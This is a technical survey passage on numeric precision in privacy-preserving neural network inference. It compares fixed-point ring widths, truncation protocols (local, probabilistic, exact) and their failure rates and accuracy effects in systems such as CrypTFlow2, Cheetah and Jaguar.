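A model owner who knows the weights can find a tighter bound that is just as safe. The sum is largest when every activation with a positive weight is at its maximum and every other activation is 0. In the three-term example of affine quantisation, the weights minus their zero-point were 9, −55 and 103, and the activations could range from 0 to 255. The sum therefore lies between −14,025 and 28,560, while the general bound for three terms is 195,075. The owner can do this calculation for every output channel before the protocol starts.

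These guarantees depend on the clamping in affine quantisation, which gives every layer a known input range. Plain fixed point has no clamping, so the bound for one layer becomes the input range for the next. If the absolute weights of each channel add up to 10, the bound grows tenfold with every layer and reaches 10^50 times the input range after fifty layers. Real activations are far smaller, so the worst-case bound is of little use for choosing the modulus of a deep fixed-point network.

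### Why deep networks must rescale

Truncation takes extra work in a protocol or a proof, but without it the number of fractional bits grows with every layer. With 12 fractional bits in the input and 12 in every weight, the first layer's output has 24, and each later layer adds another 12. After 20 layers the fractional part takes up 252 bits. In BN254, a 254-bit prime field common in proof systems, that leaves two bits for the sign and the integer part. ResNet-50, with 50 layers in sequence, would need 612 fractional bits. A 64-bit ring would be too small by the fifth layer.

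The other way to avoid truncation is to use fewer fractional bits. According to *Bionetta*, keras2circom, a tool that turns neural networks into circuits for zero-knowledge proofs, cannot scale each weight by more than about 10^(76/depth), since the field has roughly 10^76 elements. The limit is 340 for 30 layers, or a little over 8 fractional bits, and 33 for the 50 layers of ResNet-50, or about 5 fractional bits. A weight of 0.0371 would then become 1, which represents 0.030, and every weight smaller than 0.015 in magnitude would become 0.

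Some systems replace ReLU with a polynomial because multiplying is simpler than comparing, but this makes the number of fractional bits grow much faster. In a network that squares after each layer, multiplying by the weights adds 12 fractional bits, and squaring then doubles the total. Starting from 12, the count reaches 48 after the first layer, 120 after the second and 264 after the third, which overflows a 254-bit field. *Bionetta* keeps ReLU partly for this reason.

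*Bionetta* truncates only when the next multiplication would overflow the field. For example, if x has 80 fractional bits, x⁵ would have 400 without truncation, far too many for the field. The prover instead computes x³, which has 240, and truncates it to 80. Multiplying by x², which has 160, gives 240 again, and a second truncation restores 80. A wide field thus allows several multiplications between truncations, whereas a 64-bit ring with 24 fractional bits allows only one.

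### Searching for the best setting

Worst-case bounds are too loose for fixed point, so its users rely on data instead. Athos, Kumar and colleagues' converter, gives every number in the network the same 64-bit width and the same number of fractional bits, f. It tries every f from 0 to 63, runs each converted classifier on a validation set (labelled images set aside for tuning), and keeps the most accurate. This gave 12 fractional bits for ResNet-50 and 11 for DenseNet-121, another image classifier.

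The exact number of fractional bits, f, seems to matter little. An appendix plots ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy for 9 to 27 fractional bits on an axis from 76.2% to 76.5%, which suggests that no setting in this range loses more than about 0.3 percentage points. The axis for DenseNet-121 is wider, from 73.3% to 74.5%. When many settings perform almost equally well, chance partly determines which one scores best, as with the 24 bits in the dot product above. An owner who wants a narrow modulus could reasonably choose the smallest f that performs about as well as the best.

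Accuracy is also a coarse measure of precision. Tan, Knott and colleagues compared the output scores of secure and floating-point inference directly in *CRYPTGPU*, a three-server system that runs on graphics processors. They averaged the relative error over ten inputs. With 12 to 14 fractional bits, the error was around 1% for AlexNet on thumbnails, but almost 5% for ResNet-50, a much deeper network, on full-size photographs. ResNet-50 needed at least 15 bits to keep the error below 1%, and with 20 bits the error fell below 0.02%. These figures are roughly consistent with each additional bit halving the error.

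ResNet-50 can have errors of several percent in its scores and still classify images as well as before, because the prediction depends only on which of the 1,000 scores is highest. A small error changes the prediction only when the top two scores are close. An average of relative errors also gives a lot of weight to scores near zero, where a tiny absolute error is a large relative one. For top-1 accuracy, 12 bits can be enough, but an application that uses the scores themselves, for instance as estimates of risk, needs more.

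Athos could keep the width at 64 bits because its protocol needed the extra bits anyway to make truncation failures rare. *CrypTFlow2* (2020), a two-party successor, truncates exactly and doesn't need them, so its version of Athos searches for the best width as well as the best f. The search gave 37 bits for ResNet-50 and 32 for DenseNet-121 and SqueezeNet.

The narrower width saves a great deal of communication when *CrypTFlow2* multiplies using oblivious transfer, a technique that lets one party fetch one of several messages without the sender learning which. The communication grows with the square of the width, so 37 bits take about a third of what 64 would. Even so, ResNet-50 needs 371 GiB per image. *CrypTFlow2* can also multiply using homomorphic encryption, where communication depends on the sizes of a layer's input and output rather than on the number of multiplications, and ResNet-50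 then needs 32 GiB. On a local network, oblivious transfer was faster than homomorphic encryption for SqueezeNet and DenseNet-121 at 32 bits, but slower for ResNet-50 at 37 bits.

### The risk of relying on observed ranges

A width of 37 bits is less than a cautious bound would require. If f is 12, no weight is larger than 1 and no activation exceeds 16, a sum of 4,608 terms could reach 73,728. That needs 42 bits, whereas 37 bits allow only sums up to 4,096. The narrower ring works on real images because positive and negative terms largely cancel. If the signs were random, a sum of 4,608 terms of similar size would typically be about 68 times as large as one term (roughly the square root of 4,608).

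A later input could produce a larger sum than any in the validation set, and even a slight overflow causes a large error. In the 37-bit ring, a sum of 4,100 becomes −4,092, which the next ReLU turns into 0. A sum of −4,100 becomes 4,092, which passes through ReLU unchanged and feeds into every channel of the next layer.

Testing on more images reduces this risk but does not remove it. If no sum wraps on 10,000 validation images, one can be 95% confident that wrapping affects fewer than 0.03% of similar images. This bound does not apply to images of a different kind. Alvarez-Valle, Bhatu and colleagues (2020), in *Secure Medical Image Analysis with CrypTFlow*, used Athos on a network that detects lung diseases in chest X-rays and observed no loss of accuracy, but a hospital with an unfamiliar scanner could not count on the same result. A search that measures only accuracy can also miss sums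 that wrap without changing the predicted class. It would be safer to record the largest sum in each layer and add a few bits to the modulus, since each bit doubles the margin.

Overflow causes another problem in zero-knowledge proofs, because a wrapped result is still correct modulo p and its proof passes verification unless the circuit also checks ranges. A dishonest prover who controls the input could look for one that wraps to the answer they want.

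Athos leaks a little information by making f public, but Kumar and colleagues argue that earlier systems leaked just as much, because their designers chose f by hand and published it too. *CrypTFlow2* reveals the width as well as f. With widths up to 64 bits, there are 2,080 combinations of the two, which raises the leak from at most 6 bits to about 11. That leak is negligible next to millions of secret weights, though it may hint at how large the model's activations get.

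### What the hardware allows

Processors work on words of 32 or 64 bits. A 37-bit number occupies a 64-bit word, so narrowing the ring from 64 bits to 37 shortens the messages but does not speed up ordinary arithmetic. A 72-bit ring, such as the one Dalskov and colleagues use to hide the scales, needs two words per number. Narrowing the ring to 32 bits saves both computation and communication, but restricts the size and precision of the numbers. Falcon, an earlier three-server system, uses 13 fractional bits in a 32-bit ring, so sums cannot exceed 32. Tan and colleagues consider 15 fractional bits necessary for ResNet-50, which would lower the limit to 2, and they conclude that a 32-bit ring is too small for such networks.

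Graphics processors (GPUs) are very fast at convolutions and matrix multiplications, but the optimised library routines for these operations accept only floating-point numbers. A protocol needs exact integers modulo 2^64, and a 64-bit floating-point number has only 52 bits of mantissa. Small weights don't help, because the GPU multiplies shares, and a share is a random 64-bit number however small the secret is.

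Tan and colleagues solve this by cutting each 64-bit share into four blocks of 16 bits:

a = a₀ + 2^16·a₁ + 2^32·a₂ + 2^48·a₃.

Multiplying two such numbers gives sixteen products of blocks, with each aᵢbⱼ scaled by 2^(16(i+j)). If i + j is 4 or more, that factor is a multiple of 2^64, so the scaled product is zero modulo 2^64, and only ten products need to be computed. The same decomposition works for whole matrices, so the GPU performs ten floating-point matrix multiplications, converts the results to integers, and shifts and adds them modulo 2^64.

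The method is exact as long as no floating-point sum exceeds 2^52. The product of two 16-bit blocks is less than 2^32, so the GPU can safely add 2^20 of them, or about a million. ResNet-50 needs only 4,608. Using three blocks of 22 bits would reduce the number of matrix multiplications from ten to six, but each product could then take up 44 bits, so the GPU could safely add only 256 of them. The limit applies to partial sums as well as the final one, because floating-point numbers that grow too large are rounded instead of wrapping around, and the lost digits cannot be recovered.

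Running the ten multiplications in parallel saves some time, but Tan and colleagues found that a convolution still took about twice as long as a single floating-point one on 64 × 64 inputs and about nine times as long on 224 × 224 inputs. The GPU was still far faster than an ordinary processor, taking 0.14 seconds instead of 23.9 for one secure convolution on a 512 × 512 colour image. A 32-bit ring would need only three products of 16-bit blocks instead of ten, so the owner's choice of precision also affects how much work the GPU has to do.

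Prime fields are less suited to GPUs. Tan and colleagues found that reducing an array modulo a prime took about 40 times as long on a GPU as adding two arrays entry by entry, so they chose protocols that work modulo a power of two.

### A different width for each layer

Athos uses one precision for the whole network, although some layers tolerate rounding much better than others. *UFO* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a two-party system for image classifiers, chooses a bit width for each layer. It estimates how sensitive each layer is to rounding, then assigns bits to maximise accuracy within a limit on total communication. Quantisation-aware training then adapts the network to these widths.

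The savings come from how their protocol multiplies. It handles the weights one bit at a time, and for each bit it sends messages whose length depends on the width of the activations. The communication for a matrix multiplication is therefore proportional to the number of multiplications, times the width of the weights, times the width of the activations. With 2-bit weights and 6-bit activations, the product of the two widths is 12, compared with 64 when both are 8 bits wide. Zeng and colleagues point out that homomorphic encryption would not benefit in the same way, because its ciphertexts have to be much wider than the numbers inside them.

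A dot product can need a much larger ring than its inputs do. With signed 2-bit weights and 6-bit activations, a dot product of 4,608 terms can reach 294,912, which requires a 20-bit ring. The servers must therefore move the activations from a small ring to a larger one before adding, but copying their shares unchanged can change the value they represent. In the earlier example of secret sharing modulo 256, the shares 201 and 60 represented 5 because their sum wrapped around. In a 16-bit ring they add up to 261. To correct this, the servers have to determine whether the original sum wrapped, while keeping the answer secret, which is essentially a secure comparison.

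These conversions can use up much of the communication that narrow widths save. *UFO* also uses Winograd convolution, which replaces many multiplications with additions. Adding shares requires no communication, but it makes the numbers larger, so more conversions are needed to prevent overflow. Zeng and colleagues bound this growth using the absolute values of the known constants in the Winograd formulas, as in the tighter bound above. In their test on ResNet-32, simply combining Winograd convolution with low precision reduced communication by only about 20%. After they merged or removed most of the conversions, communication fell by a factor of nine.

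Compared with SiRNN, an earlier system that also uses low precision, *UFO* needs 11.7 times less communication and is 1.29% more accurate. That comparison combines the effects of Winograd convolution, fewer conversions, retraining and the choice of widths, so it doesn't show how much the automatic choice contributes by itself. Unlike Athos, the method requires retraining, which an owner who has only the finished network may be unable to do. Both parties also learn the width of every layer, which reveals more about the model than a single public value of f does.

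## Rescaling after multiplication

An ordinary processor divides by 2^f with a single instruction that shifts a number's bits f places to the right. The servers in a protocol cannot do this to a secret number because each holds only a random-looking share of it, and dividing the shares separately does not always produce shares of the quotient. ResNet-50 needs about 10.6 million of these divisions per image, one for each output of its convolutions, so an error that occurs once in a million divisions would affect almost every image.

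### Truncating each share separately

The simplest method comes from SecureML, a two-server system from 2017. *On Probabilistic Truncation in Privacy-preserving Machine Learning*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, gives an example with 8-bit numbers. Suppose the secret is 75 and the servers must divide it by 16. The quotient is about 4.69, which a right shift rounds down to 4. The first server holds 75 + R and the second holds −R, where R is a random number.

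If R is 170, the first server holds 245 and the second holds 86, because −170 wraps to 86. The first server shifts 245 four places to the right and gets 15. The second negates its share to get 170, shifts that to get 10, and negates the result. The servers exchange no messages during these steps. The new shares, 15 and −10, add up to 5, which is one unit too high.

This small error is random. In a wide ring, the probability of rounding up equals the fraction that a right shift would discard. For 75/16 that fraction is 11/16, so the servers get 5 about 69% of the time and 4 otherwise, for an average of 4.69. This is called probabilistic truncation. It is arguably better than a right shift, which always rounds down and so biases the results. If the discarded bits are evenly distributed, the mean squared error is 1/6 for probabilistic truncation and 1/3 for a right shift, measured in units of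 the last place.

A different R can cause a much larger error. If R is 224, then 75 + 224 = 299, which wraps to 43. The first server shifts 43 to get 2, the second shifts 224 to get 14, and the result is 2 − 14 = −12. In this truncation failure, the wrap removed 256 from the first server's share, so the result after division by 16 is 16 too low.

In general, a failure shifts the result by 2^(ℓ−f) units, which is about 1.1 trillion in real value with 12 fractional bits in a 64-bit ring. The sign also flips, as in an overflow, so a negative number can pass through the next ReLU as a huge positive one.

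SecureML's method does not extend directly to three servers. Two shares of a small positive number almost always wrap exactly once when added, and the second server's negation accounts for that wrap. Three random shares wrap once about half the time and twice otherwise. ABY3, a three-server system from 2018, therefore prepares shares of a random number r and of r/2^f in advance. The servers reveal x + r, shift it, and subtract their shares of r/2^f. Each truncation needs a round of communication and has the same two errors, because x + r can still wrap.

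### How often truncation fails

In the example, truncation fails when 75 + R is at least 256, which is true for 75 of the 256 possible values of R. In general, truncating a number x fails with probability |x|/2^ℓ. *CrypTen* (2021), which describes a library for machine learning under MPC, derives the same probability for any number of parties. The library could correct the error by computing whether a wrap occurred, but this is difficult in practice, so it proceeds as if none had and occasionally gives a wrong result.

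Zhou and colleagues use a simpler expression. If x is the number before truncation, with 2f fractional bits, and |x| is below 2^ℓx, they put the probability of failure at 2^−(ℓ−ℓx−1). They write this as an equality, but it is an upper bound at least twice the true probability.

For ResNet-50 in a 64-bit ring with ℓx = 30, which covers sums up to 64 at 12 fractional bits, the expected number of failures per image is at most about 0.001. In a 32-bit ring with ℓx = 20, which covers sums up to 16 at 8 fractional bits, the bound is about 5,000.

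The next table uses the exact probability to estimate the number of failures more closely, assuming a 64-bit ring and convolution outputs with an average magnitude of 1. If the average is 3, the number of failures triples.

| Fractional bits | Chance of failure for a value of 1 | Expected failures per image |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2^−40 | 0.00001 |
| 15 | 2^−34 | 0.0006 |
| 20 | 2^−24 | 0.6 |
| 26 | 2^−12 | 2,600 |

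Each additional fractional bit makes failures four times as frequent. Yet Piranha, a 2022 platform for secure computation on graphics processors, recommended 26 fractional bits in a 64-bit ring and reported good accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found the reason in its code, which always used 2^26 as the mask r instead of a random number. Adding this small number almost never causes a wrap, so the tests did not reveal the failures. In real use, a fixed mask would also fail to hide the values it was added to.

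They repeated the tests with random masks. The accuracy of VGG-16, a large image classifier, fell from 88.31% to about 10% on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing among ten classes. On Tiny ImageNet it fell from 54.89% to 0.5% or less. The group had already reported the problem in its 2023 paper on the Bicoptor 2.0 system, where it suggested 15 fractional bits for a 64-bit ring. Zhou and colleagues also reject Falcon's setting of 13 fractional bits in a 32-bit ring, where a value of 1 fails once in 64 truncations.

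As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues propose truncating both factors before multiplying them. This restored VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 88.29% with a nominal 26 fractional bits. But each factor has only 13 fractional bits when the servers multiply them, so the model owner could have chosen 13 from the start.

A given failure rate is more serious in larger networks. *Cheetah*, by Huang, Lu and colleagues, gives the example of DELPHI, an earlier two-party system with a 41-bit ring and a failure probability of about 2^−19 per truncation. ResNet-50's first convolution alone needs about 800,000 truncations, so the probability of at least one failure would be 78%. All the network's convolutions together would produce about 20 failures per image.

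*High Performance Logistic Regression for Privacy-Preserving Genome Analysis* (2020) describes a training run with more than seven billion secure multiplications, in which a single truncation failure could replace a weight with a random number and ruin the rest of the training. The system uses 10 to 12 fractional bits in a 64-bit ring, and the paper gives the failure probability as 2^−53. That looks too low, because the formula counts the fractional bits only once, and a product has twice as many before truncation. For products of magnitude 1, the probability is between 2^−44 and 2^−40, so the expected number of failures in seven billion truncations is still at most about 0.006.

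### Preventing failures

The most direct remedy is to add slack, meaning more bits in the modulus than the values need. Each extra bit halves the failure rate but lengthens every message in the protocol. In practice, the choice is often between a 32-bit and a 64-bit ring. Fantastic Four, a four-server system by Dalskov, Escudero and Keller, needed an 80-bit ring to make local truncation (truncating the shares separately) reliable enough. A 64-bit ring with a better truncation protocol was twice as efficient, mainly because 80-bit arithmetic is slow on 64-bit processors.

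Zhou and colleagues found a way to avoid failures without extra slack or communication, but it leaves the result in a smaller ring. A failure changes the result by exactly 2^(ℓ−f), which is 16 in the example, so the wrong result, −12, equals the right one, 4, modulo 16. The smaller ring suits a comparison, which is faster on narrower numbers. But the next multiplication needs the full width again, and widening the shares takes a secure comparison, as in *UFO*.

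Dalskov and colleagues detect the wrap with a random number r that the servers hold in shared form, bit by bit. Suppose that x is at least 0 and less than 2^(ℓ−1), so that its top bit is 0. The servers reveal c = x + r modulo 2^ℓ. Let c′ and r′ be c and r without their top bits. Adding x to r′ may produce a carry b into the top position, and b is 1 exactly when the top bits of c and r differ. It follows that

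x = c′ − r′ + b·2^(ℓ−1).

The servers then divide each term by 2^f. They can shift c′ directly because it is public, and they can assemble the shifted r′ from its shared bits. They can compute b without secure multiplication because one of the two top bits is public. The result is either exact or one unit too high.

With x = 75 and r = 224, the mask that caused the failure above, c is 43. The top bit of r is 1 and that of c is 0, so b is 1. Without its top bit, r is 96. Dividing by 16 gives 2 − 6 + 8 = 4, which is correct.

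To handle negative numbers, the servers add 2^(ℓ−2) before truncating and subtract 2^(ℓ−2−f) afterwards. This uses up one bit of the modulus, because x must now lie between −2^(ℓ−2) and 2^(ℓ−2). Truncation never fails within that range. *SoK* (Harth-Kitzerow, Suresh and Carle, 2025) prints the offset as 2^(ℓ−1), which would set the top bit of a positive number instead of keeping it at 0.

The protection requires extra communication. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues count one ring element per truncation in one round for ABY3, and ten in three rounds for the three-server protocol of Dalskov and colleagues. Their own protocol sends three elements in advance and two during the computation, in one round. They can also merge the truncation with a following ReLU or batch normalisation, so that it adds no communication after the client's input arrives.

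### Exact truncation

Exact truncation removes the one-unit error as well. Suppose that two servers hold x₀ and x₁, shares of a non-negative number x. Then

⌊x/2^f⌋ = ⌊x₀/2^f⌋ + ⌊x₁/2^f⌋ + u − w·2^(ℓ−f),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The bit u is 1 if the last f bits of the two shares add up to 2^f or more, and w is 1 if the whole shares wrap when added. For the shares 245 and 86, the shifted shares are 15 and 5. The last four bits are worth 5 and 6, which add up to less than 16, so u is 0. The whole shares add up to 331, so w is 1. The result is 15 + 5 − 16 = 4.

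Each server can shift its own share, but u and w depend on both shares, so computing them requires secure comparisons. *CrypTFlow2* computes them with a comparison protocol designed for the purpose, and its results match those of the same fixed-point program run in the clear, bit for bit. A model owner can therefore test the converted network on thousands of images without cryptography and know that the secure version will make the same predictions. With probabilistic truncation, however, two runs on the same image can give slightly different scores.

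According to Huang and colleagues, truncation accounts for more than half of the communication in *CrypTFlow2*. Their formula for its truncation protocol gives about 7,400 bits per number when ℓ = 37 and f = 12. They found experimentally that truncation failures ruin predictions but one-unit errors barely affect them, even in large networks. Cheetah therefore computes w and leaves out u.

Truncation takes fewer bits when the servers already know that x is not negative, as they do after a ReLU. Then w is 1 exactly when at least one share has a top bit of 1, so the servers only have to combine two hidden bits instead of comparing two long numbers. This brings a truncation to 13ℓ bits, or 481 for ℓ = 37.

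Over a wide-area network, Cheetah runs ResNet-50 in under 2.5 minutes with less than 2.3 GB of communication. It is about 5.6 times as fast as *CrypTFlow2* and sends about 12.9 times less data. Much of this improvement comes from better convolutions and comparisons.

Some researchers dispute that the small error is harmless. Zou, Xiao and Zhang, in *Semi-Honest 2-Party Faithful Truncation from Two-Bit Extraction*, consider it essential to remove both errors in large applications. Bittner and colleagues found that their 8-bit speech classifier kept its accuracy of 70.32% with exact truncation but scored 64.38% with probabilistic truncation, getting about 28 fewer of the 475 test recordings right. They note that Dalskov and colleagues had warned of such a loss without measuring it. The classifier was faster with probabilistic truncation, taking 0.15 seconds instead of 0.26 in the best three-server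 setting.

Bittner and colleagues do not investigate the cause. One possibility is that a unit is a large step in an 8-bit network, where it is 1/255 of the activation range, whereas with 12 fractional bits it is only 0.00024. Another is a systematic bias from rounding. A common way to round to the nearest integer is to add half a unit and then round down. If a protocol adds the half but then truncates probabilistically, its results are half a unit too high on average. The accuracy figure may also come from a single run, since all four two-party protocols scored exactly 64.38%, although random rounding should make the accuracy vary slightly.

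### Prime fields and secret shifts

In a prime field, the servers can also divide exactly in another way. To divide 75 by 16, they subtract the remainder, 11, and multiply the resulting 64 by the inverse of 16, which gives 4. Computing the remainder of a hidden number is the difficult part. The exact protocol that Bittner and colleagues used does this with a secure comparison, which the probabilistic protocol omits.

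*NOMAI* (2026), a system in which many clients train a model together, uses primes of the form 2^b − 1. Shifts are simple in these fields, and the top bits of the masked value and the mask are enough to correct for wraparound. Its truncation needs one bit of slack and can be delayed until after several multiplications. Zero-knowledge proofs also use prime fields, but the prover knows the numbers and has to prove that it divided them correctly.

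In affine quantisation, each layer needs its own shift. To keep these shifts secret, Dalskov and colleagues choose a public maximum N. If a layer needs a shift of n places, the model owner secret-shares the number 2^(N−n). The servers multiply each of the layer's results by this number and then truncate by N places, as they do in every layer. For example, if N = 6 and n = 4, the servers multiply 75 by 4 to get 300, then divide by 64 and round down to get 4.

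### Whether the rounding leaks information

Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues also describe a dispute over whether probabilistic truncation is secure. Li and colleagues objected in 2023 that it does not meet the standard definition of secure computation, which compares a protocol with an imaginary trusted party that receives the secret, truncates it and returns new shares. If that party rounds at random, its choice is independent of anything the servers know. In local truncation, however, the direction of rounding depends on R, which one server knows.

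In the 8-bit example, R = 170, so the last four bits of R are worth 10. The result is 5 if the last four bits of the secret are worth at least 6, and 4 otherwise. A server that knew R and later saw the result would therefore learn something about the discarded bits, which the trusted party would never have revealed.

Santos and colleagues replied in 2024 by proving the existing protocols secure under a different definition, in which the trusted party's rounding also depends on the masks. The proof establishes what the protocols guarantee, but its definition allows the dependence that Li and colleagues objected to. In ordinary inference the practical risk seems small, because the truncated values stay hidden and only the final scores or the predicted class are revealed. Model owners who want to avoid this dependence can use exact truncation or Orca's protocol, whose rounding does not depend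 on the randomness that masks the input.

### Truncating a ciphertext

Hybrid systems such as Cheetah compute convolutions under homomorphic encryption, convert the results to shares, and then truncate the shares. *Jaguar* truncates the ciphertexts before converting them to shares. It uses the BFV encryption scheme, in which a ciphertext is two lists of N integers modulo q. Combining these lists with the secret key gives Δ·m plus noise, where m is the message and Δ is a large factor that keeps the noise from corrupting m.

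The server shifts every integer in both lists f places to the right, which requires no communication. To decrypt, the client first rounds away the noise, which recovers m in full, and then drops the last f bits. The method needs 2^f to divide Δ. *Jaguar* achieves this by making both q and the message modulus powers of two. Standard homomorphic encryption software builds q from odd primes because they speed up polynomial multiplication, so *Jaguar* also needs a new way to compute convolutions.

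The shift discards some bits of the ciphertext, and these act as additional noise. Each integer loses less than 2^f, and decryption combines up to N + 1 such losses. Truncation is exact as long as the original noise stays below

Δ/2 − (N + 1)·2^f.

With Δ = 2^24, N = 2,048 and f = 9, the limit is about 7.3 million. The tested layer that comes closest to it is in MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, where the limit is 25.9 standard deviations away. These figures apply to a single convolution. The system then converts the result to shares and starts again with fresh ciphertexts.

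The theorem covers the ciphertext but not the conversion to shares. Before the client decrypts, the server must mask the result so that the client learns only a share. The client's rounding step recovers all the bits of the message, so the mask must also cover the bits the client will drop. Adding such a mask can produce a carry from those bits, which would bring back the one-unit error.

Truncating early also makes ReLU faster. *Jaguar* cuts its 30-bit messages to 21 bits before ReLU, which halves the combined communication for ReLU and truncation in ResNet-50. Across three networks, *Jaguar* was between 2.07 and 3.72 times as fast as Cheetah. These tests ran with the processor's vector instructions switched off, so the gap may differ in normal use. For ResNet-50, *Jaguar* sent 1.28 times as much data as Rhombus, another hybrid system.

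### Accuracy in practice

*Truncation Untangled*, which Harth-Kitzerow and Carle released in 2024 as a first version of the later study with Suresh, is the broadest comparison of truncation methods for shares. It covers local, one-bit-slack and exact truncation, all implemented in the same software, for three semi-honest servers and for four servers of which one may cheat. The tests used rings of 16, 32 and 64 bits with a wide range of fractional bits, and the results were compared with ordinary floating-point inference in PyTorch.

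For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the floating-point baseline was 81.74%. The following results are for a 32-bit ring with 5 fractional bits.

| Truncation | Basic version | With adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 11.62% | 18.36% |
| Probabilistic, one bit of slack | 51.47% | 81.05% |
| Exact | 80.76% | 80.86% |

One adjustment is to use fewer fractional bits for the public fractions, such as 1/4, that the servers multiply by in average pooling. With 5 fractional bits, 1/4 becomes the integer 8, which makes the number eight times as large before truncation, whereas with 2 fractional bits it becomes 1 and the number does not grow. This change alone raised the accuracy of the one-bit-slack protocol to 81.05%. The other adjustment postpones truncation until after ReLU has turned all negative numbers into 0, for which truncation is very unlikely to fail.

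The very low score of local truncation is partly due to the network. Exact truncation fails only when the sums themselves overflow, which happened for this VGG-16 above 5 fractional bits in the 32-bit ring and above 21 in the 64-bit ring. Both limits allow sums up to about two million. One more fractional bit would lower that maximum to about 500,000, so some sums in this network must be larger than that. At 5 fractional bits in a 32-bit ring, local truncation of a sum of one million fails about a quarter of the time. The same overflow calculation gives sums of at most about 128 for the pretrained ImageNet version of VGG-16.

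Harth-Kitzerow and Carle also trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with average pooling in place of max pooling. Its baseline accuracy was 73.34%, which is low for this dataset, where well-trained ResNets exceed 90%. They trained a second version with weight decay, which keeps weights small by shrinking them slightly at every training step, and it reached 74.71%. The next table shows which numbers of fractional bits kept the loss of accuracy within 1%.

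| Truncation | 32-bit ring | 64-bit ring | 32-bit, weight decay | 64-bit, weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | none | 6–18 | none | 6–20 |
| Probabilistic, one bit of slack | none | 6–21 | 6–7 | 6–22 |
| Exact | 6–11 | 6–27 | 7–13 | 7–29 |

Harth-Kitzerow and Carle write that every method except local truncation nearly matches the baseline accuracy with 32 bits and 5 fractional bits. In their detailed results, "nearly" can mean a loss of up to 5%. Without weight decay, only exact truncation stayed within 1% of the baseline in the 32-bit ring. No method exceeded 40% accuracy in a 16-bit ring.

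Weight decay made the sums smaller. Judging by the upper limits for exact truncation, the largest useful range fell from about 512 to about 32. As a result, the one-bit-slack protocol came within 1% in the 32-bit ring, and local truncation came within 5% at exactly 6 fractional bits. Smaller weights also need finer steps, which explains why exact truncation required at least 7 fractional bits instead of 6. Applying weight decay to a finished network requires retraining it.

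In the 64-bit ring without weight decay, the one-bit-slack protocol and exact truncation both became accurate at 6 fractional bits, so random rounding did no visible harm even with coarse steps. This supports Huang and colleagues. One bit of slack should lower the upper limit on fractional bits by at most one, but for ResNet-50 the limit fell from 27 to 21. The two pretrained ImageNet networks showed no such gap at the same tolerance, and the study does not explain the difference.

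Harth-Kitzerow and Carle tested pretrained VGG-16 and AlexNet models on 128 ImageNet images, so each image accounts for 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. The baseline accuracies were 82.81% for VGG-16 and 62.50% for AlexNet. The one-bit-slack protocol matched both exactly in a 32-bit ring with 10 fractional bits. Local truncation lost more than 5% accuracy at every setting in the 32-bit ring. In the 64-bit ring, it matched the baseline with 7 to 9 fractional bits for VGG-16 and with 11 for AlexNet.

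They also compared VGG-16's final scores with those of the floating-point model. With the one-bit-slack protocol, 64 bits and 13 fractional bits, no score was off by more than 0.012, while the five highest scores for each image were always at least 0.22 apart. Errors this small could not have changed the order of the top five classes for those images.

Harth-Kitzerow and Carle recommend a 32-bit ring with 10 fractional bits as a starting point, together with one-bit-slack truncation, exact truncation or a mixture. The mixture uses local truncation only for average pooling, where numbers grow little, and one-bit slack everywhere else. For local truncation on ImageNet, they recommend 64 bits with 8 to 18 fractional bits. With three servers on a 1 Gbit/s network with a 2-millisecond delay, VGG-16 took 8.75 seconds with one-bit slack in the 32-bit ring and 19.28 seconds with local truncation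 in the 64-bit ring.

The best choice for ResNet-50 is less clear. On CIFAR-10 without weight decay, the only 32-bit option within 1% of the baseline was exact truncation, and its faster version took 11.92 seconds. Local truncation in the 64-bit ring took 8.12 seconds and was just as accurate within its recommended range of 6 to 7 fractional bits. The one-bit-slack protocol took 5.68 seconds in the 32-bit ring, but it stayed within 1% only when the model was trained with weight decay. The study did not test ResNet-50 on ImageNet. If the owner of a pretrained ResNet-50 cannot retrain it, a 64-bit ring with about 15 fractional bits is safer than the generally recommended 32-bit ring. It keeps local truncation failures rare and provides the precision that Tan and colleagues found necessary for accurate scores.

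## ReLU, pooling, batch normalisation and residual additions

Convolutions and the fully connected layer do nearly all of ResNet-50's multiplications and so cause most of its rounding. The other operations add little error, but their comparisons can take up most of the running time. The table gives the work for one 224 × 224 image.

| Operation | Work per image | Error in fixed point | Error with a scale per array |
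|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 9.1 million comparisons | none | none |
| Max pooling | 1.6 million comparisons | none | none |
| Batch normalisation | none after folding | indirect, through the weights | indirect, through the weights |
| Residual additions | 5.5 million additions | none | rounding to a common scale |
| Average pooling | 2,048 averages | rounding of 1/49 and of the result | avoidable |
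| Choice of the class | 999 comparisons | none | none |

### Comparisons are exact but slow

ReLU multiplies x by a bit that is 1 if x is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. This bit has no fractional part, so the product needs no truncation, and the servers get exactly the integer that an ordinary computer would. Max pooling also uses ReLU, because max(u, v) = u + ReLU(v − u). In ResNet-50, max pooling finds the largest of nine values in each of 200,704 windows, which takes eight comparisons per window in four successive stages.

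Both operations work directly on quantised integers that share a scale and a zero-point. The scale m is positive, so m(a − z) ≤ m(b − z) exactly when a ≤ b.

Most of the time in a secure ReLU is spent finding the sign of the input. In *Accelerating ReLU for MPC-Based Private Inference with a Communication-Efficient Sign Estimation*, Maeng and Suh (2024) ran ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 with the CrypTen library. ReLU took 93% of the running time. Within ReLU, the circuit that adds the two shares bit by bit to find the sign accounted for 83% of the communication, and the final multiplication by the sign bit for only 7%. ReLU's share of the running time was so high partly because the servers knew the weights and average pooling replaced max pooling.

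### Finding the sign from fewer bits

HummingBird, which Maeng and Suh built on CrypTen, computes the sign from only some of the bits. A protocol needs 64-bit shares to keep sums and products from wrapping, but the activations are much smaller. If two shares add up to x modulo 2^64, their last k bits add up to x modulo 2^k. The servers can therefore ignore the upper bits and find the sign in the smaller ring whenever −2^(k−1) ≤ x < 2^(k−1). They then multiply the sign bit by the original 64-bit shares, so the result keeps its full width.

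The shares 201 and 60 represent 5 modulo 256. Their last four bits are 9 and 12, which add up to 21, or 5 modulo 16. This is in the lower half of the range 0 to 15, so the secret is positive. The shares 201 and 50 represent −5. Their last four bits add up to 11, which is in the upper half, so the secret is negative. A secret of 12 would be misread as negative because it is too large for a signed four-bit number.

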